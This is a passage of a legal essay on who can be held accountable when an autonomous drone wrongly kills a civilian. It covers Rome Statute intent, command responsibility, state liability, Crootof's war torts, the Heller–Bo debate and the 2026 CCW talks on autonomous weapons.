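The prosecution would probably fail on Article 30. Under that article, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014 the court's appeals judges, ruling on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, held that such awareness requires virtual certainty, which the colonel did not have. If the report had shown that 2 per cent of the drone's attacks hit the wrong person, he would have expected any given attack to hit the right one. He foresaw a risk and took it, which lawyers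 call recklessness, and recklessness does not satisfy Article 30. Bo adds that, according to a 2008 decision of the court, attacking civilians requires direct intent, so even foreseeing the deaths as a side effect may not be enough.

The prosecutor might try adding up the risks. If the drone makes 200 attacks, the chance that it kills at least one wrong person is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, which is close to virtual certainty. But an artillery commander who fires enough shells can also be virtually certain that some will kill civilians, and few people would call him a war criminal for that alone. The statute covers such deaths under a separate crime, launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians. Four expected deaths in 200 attacks might not be clearly excessive.

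Other judges have accepted less than certainty. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that a person can attack civilians "wilfully" by being reckless. The colonel might well be guilty by that test, so the gap in this case comes partly from the wording of the Rome Statute, which states could change. Bo expects the law to move in this direction, with responsibility depending more on which risks the user of a weapon could foresee and understand.

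A national court might already be able to act. Military law in many countries punishes negligent killing or dereliction of duty, and an officer who ignored a written warning would be an obvious defendant. The sentence would be lighter than for a war crime, and the widow might find it insulting. But it would fit what the colonel did, because he took a bad risk with her husband's life without wanting him dead.

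### Why the drone is not a subordinate

*Command responsibility* is a superior's legal responsibility for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It looks like a way around Article 30, because under Article 28 a military commander who did not know about the crimes can still be guilty if he should have known and failed to take reasonable measures. Bo reports that many people regard command responsibility as a panacea for the accountability gap.

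Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for crimes that his forces commit. A crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and a drone has neither, so there is no crime by a subordinate for the commander to have prevented. The commander is also supposed to hand offenders over for investigation and prosecution, which he can hardly do with a drone. Alessandra Spadaro put this objection in the title of her 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

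Adding a human subordinate does not necessarily make a commander responsible. Suppose a lieutenant launched the drone and the colonel was supposed to supervise her. If she meant it to kill civilians and he should have known, he is guilty under Article 28. If she was merely careless, she probably committed no war crime, so neither the colonel nor the general above him has command responsibility for one.

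Oddly, a colonel would be guilty if he failed to stop a criminal lieutenant, who has a will of her own, but not if he failed to stop a defective drone that he could have chosen not to deploy. To convict him by treating the drone as a subordinate, judges would have to find that it had committed a crime, and the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

Creating an offence of failing to supervise a weapon properly would be simpler. Bo expects the law will have to punish omissions more often, because people who work with these systems will increasingly be there to watch them, and most of their wrongdoing will be failing to step in. Such an offence would not require anyone to pretend that the colonel had aimed at the surveyor or that the drone had committed murder. It would still need a fair standard of supervision, since nobody can stop an attack that is over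 before the warning light comes on.

### The state's responsibility

The judges at Nuremberg did not let individuals escape responsibility by claiming that they had acted for their states. A state also remains responsible for what its army does, whether or not a court convicts any of its officers. Article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly preserves this responsibility.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An army is an organ of the state, so what a colonel does on duty counts as the state's conduct, even if he exceeds his orders. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, argues that this still holds when a machine carries out the attack. He would ask whether the state had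 reviewed the weapon's legality, whether people had supervised it and whether the army had used it within predictable limits.

The widow has a strong case under these rules. She needn't prove what the colonel intended or find the engineer who made the mistake. The army had a duty to take feasible precautions, it had a report about tripods, and it sent the drone anyway. The state would owe full reparation for her husband's death, and that can include an apology as well as money.

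But state responsibility requires a breach. Suppose the army had tested the drone thoroughly and nobody had reason to suspect a problem with tripods. The law requires only feasible precautions, so perhaps nobody broke it. State responsibility therefore helps when an institution was careless but no individual committed a crime. It helps much less in the hard case where everybody took reasonable care.

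Holding a state responsible is also slow. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, found Uganda responsible for violations during its war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court did not set the reparations until 2022, when it awarded $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people. The money went to the Congolese government rather than to the families. The widow could not have started such a case herself, and she would probably fail if she sued the foreign state in her own country's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian judges had to respect Germany's immunity even from claims over Nazi war crimes.

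Taxpayers who had nothing to do with the drone would pay for the surveyor's death, but they would be paying a debt, like the guarantor of a friend's loan. Nobody would be calling them killers, so this would not conflict with Ezekiel, though it might seem to.

### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes to make states pay without proof of fault. In a 2016 article she argued that autonomous weapons might do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down an airliner, without any human acting intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law would have nobody to punish. She therefore proposed *war torts*, serious violations of the laws of war for which the state would be liable. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation.)

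In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm that an army causes lawfully. Bo quotes her claim that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". Existing law provides for punishing war criminals and for reparations from states that break the rules, but the family of someone killed in a lawful attack is usually owed nothing. Under Crootof's proposal, the state would compensate that family too.

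Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state that launches a satellite liable for the damage the satellite does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. Similarly, the people who launch an autonomous weapon may be unable to predict exactly where the harm will fall, but they have chosen to expose others to the risk.

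Liability without fault could also make armies more careful, if the payments were large enough. Suppose better sensors would cost $1 million and save five civilians. An army that looked only at its budget would buy them if each death cost it more than $200,000. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often paid families a few thousand dollars per death. By contrast, after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. At a few thousand dollars per death, the sensors would cost the army more than compensating the families, which suggests that a compensation scheme could easily let armies kill unlawfully for little money.

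The main obstacle to war torts is that states would have to agree to them, and those that expect to use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to. The American payment for the airliner also came without any admission of liability. A family can thus receive a fair sum without anyone telling them why their son died. Crootof presents war torts as an addition to criminal law, which seems right. They could compensate the family, but to provide an explanation as well, they would have to require the state to investigate and publish its findings.

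### Would a human soldier have faced trial?

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2023 that people who worry about this are comparing machines with an imaginary army. Bo's article, in the same journal, is a reply to his. Heller points out that a soldier who fires at a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime if it turns out to be full of civilians. Nor does a soldier whose reliable missile malfunctions and kills a family, if he had no reason to suspect that it would.

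So there is already an accountability gap, and Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen it. He expects them to narrow it, because people under fire are frightened and angry, see what they expect to see, and trust their first impressions too much. If machines misidentify fewer targets, there will be fewer deaths for which nobody can stand trial.

Human soldiers who attack a protected site by mistake may not face criminal charges. In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. American investigators concluded that the crew and the soldiers directing it did not know it was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody was criminally charged.

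Whether machines widen the responsibility gap depends on how we measure it. Suppose that human crews wrongfully kill 10 people per 1,000 attacks and machines kill 4, and that 2 of the 10 killings are crimes but none of the 4 are. Nobody is then criminally responsible for 8 of the deaths caused by crews and all 4 caused by machines. Switching to machines halves the number of such deaths but raises their share of wrongful deaths from 80 to 100 per cent. Heller's argument works if we count deaths, which seems right if the law's purpose is to protect civilians. Someone who thinks we owe it to every victim to hold somebody responsible may prefer percentages, though it would be strange to prefer human crews, who kill more people, because some of their killings are crimes.

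Heller's comparison doesn't excuse the colonel. The missile operator in his example is innocent because he suspected nothing, whereas the colonel had been told.

Bo disputes the comparison between machines and soldiers. Armies don't publish how often their soldiers kill the wrong people, so nobody knows what error rate the machines would have to improve on. A machine's accuracy rate is measured on a sample of test data and may not hold in the next war. Many states acknowledge that it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, and states have not agreed on what rate of error would make a weapon indiscriminate. Bo also argues that sorting objects into classes is only part of what the law requires. To decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, someone has to judge the attack's military value.

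Her more original objection is that armies rarely choose between a human being and a machine. They combine the two, and the errors of each contribute to those of the other. On the Vincennes, for example, the ship's combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but in the confusion some of the crew reported that it was diving towards them. One could call this human error, or blame whoever designed screens that frightened people could misread. If errors in targeting are often like this, it makes little sense to assess people and machines separately.

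Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She blames it on laws that mostly punish intended harm, on governments that lack the will to investigate, and on the way armies divide up the work of targeting. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians and leave everyone involved feeling blameless. The analyst believes the commander pushed him into a low estimate of casualties, and the commander believes he acted on good intelligence.

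Bo is right that a poor record with human soldiers is no reason to accept the same from machines. But her argument weakens the case for banning autonomous weapons. If states could close the gap for human mistakes by punishing recklessness and paying for the harm they do, the same reforms would deal with most mistakes by machines. In the article she asks for a new way of allocating criminal responsibility rather than a ban, though she leaves open exactly whom it would convict. Much of her evidence comes from decision-support systems such as Lavender, where a person approved the targets, so it is more relevant to hurried approval than to the weapons Heller was defending.

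### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

Governments have been more willing to agree on the principle of human responsibility than on who should go to prison when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. They have negotiated mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that human beings must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another is that the technology should not be described as if it were human. The members reaffirmed the principles in December 2021, which was all they could agree on, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

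A group of government experts then worked on a more detailed text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In the version of 18 December 2025, they wrote that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must also ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and be able to investigate incidents effectively. They should give their personnel training, clear instructions and displays that people can understand.

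The sentence about machines is useful because it stops the colonel from defending himself by saying that the drone did it, and stops his government from scrapping the drone and declaring the matter closed. But it only makes people responsible for their decisions, and the colonel has something to answer for because his decision was bad. Suppose there had been no report about tripods, and he had sent a well-tested drone over a small area for ten minutes. He would be just as responsible for that decision, but it might have been a good one. If so, nobody would be to blame for the surveyor's death, even though everyone had complied with the sentence about machines.

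The experts' sentence assigns duties to states and soldiers in advance. Like Ezekiel 18:20, it does not guarantee that anyone is guilty, and investigators have to find out each time whether somebody has culpably failed in one of those duties.

The provisions on training, displays and investigations suggest that the duty to ensure individual accountability requires states to organise their forces so that people can make informed decisions and others can trace those decisions afterwards. A government could instead try to meet the duty by naming an officer to take the blame for whatever the machines do, but this would be unfair to the officer.

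Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the sentence but argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. This goes slightly too far, because a commander who releases a weapon that nobody can control is accountable for releasing it. But the statement is right that without control he will seldom be able to explain any particular death.

### What changed in September 2026

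The experts held their final session in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft and explained his changes, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said he had removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared "should" would weaken duties states already had.

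He had also reworded two later paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations, and had shortened one of them so that it did not interfere in states' internal matters. Their numbering suggests that these paragraphs covered the duties to suppress violations and to investigate incidents. If so, the changes weakened the means of holding people accountable more than the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Peru's delegate welcomed the draft's continued recognition of that principle, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

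The September draft also dropped the requirement that the weapons be explainable, which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted. The July draft had required them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the Red Cross noted in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). If a system is traceable, people investigating a death can reconstruct what the drone recorded and when it fired, but they may still be unable to say why it classified a tripod as a weapon.

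Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on human judgement, because an army might claim that judgement was not feasible in intense fighting. The worry was reasonable, since armies most want autonomous weapons for intense fighting.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Presenting it the following week, in den Bosch called it "a monumental result" and listed responsibility and accountability among the subjects it covers, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced through last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Türkiye had said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text created no new legal obligations and should not serve as a step towards a treaty.

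### The November conference

The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva in November, had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

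The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They settled on "elaborate", according to an Associated Press report on WFTV.

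This is more than the previous review conference achieved. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, and the members agreed only to ten more days of talks the following year. The new mandate at least aims to produce an instrument, but the same states can still refuse to make it binding in 2028, and armies will keep buying the weapons in the meantime.

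Russia's delegate had said in September that existing law already applies in full, that his government saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own form of it. Others could then judge a state's control inadequate only by that state's own standard.

The United States has also preferred guidance to treaties, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Its Defense Department rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The directive requires that systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. People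 who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war, so an American colonel who ignored the report on tripods might have broken the department's rules. However, the government can rewrite the directive at any time, and a foreign widow cannot enforce it.

The Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and restricts the rest. It pointed out that 163 states in a United Nations committee had called for negotiations the month before. If the convention's members cannot agree, some of those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and most of those with the weapons probably would not join.

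For any state that did join, a ban like the one the Red Cross proposes would change the colonel's case more than any clause about accountability. His drone was looking for men with rocket launchers, so it was a weapon that targets people, and he would have broken the treaty as soon as he switched it on. The landmine treaty requires its members to back the ban with criminal penalties. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, the prosecutor would only have to show that the colonel meant to launch the drone, not what he knew about tripods or foresaw about the surveyor.
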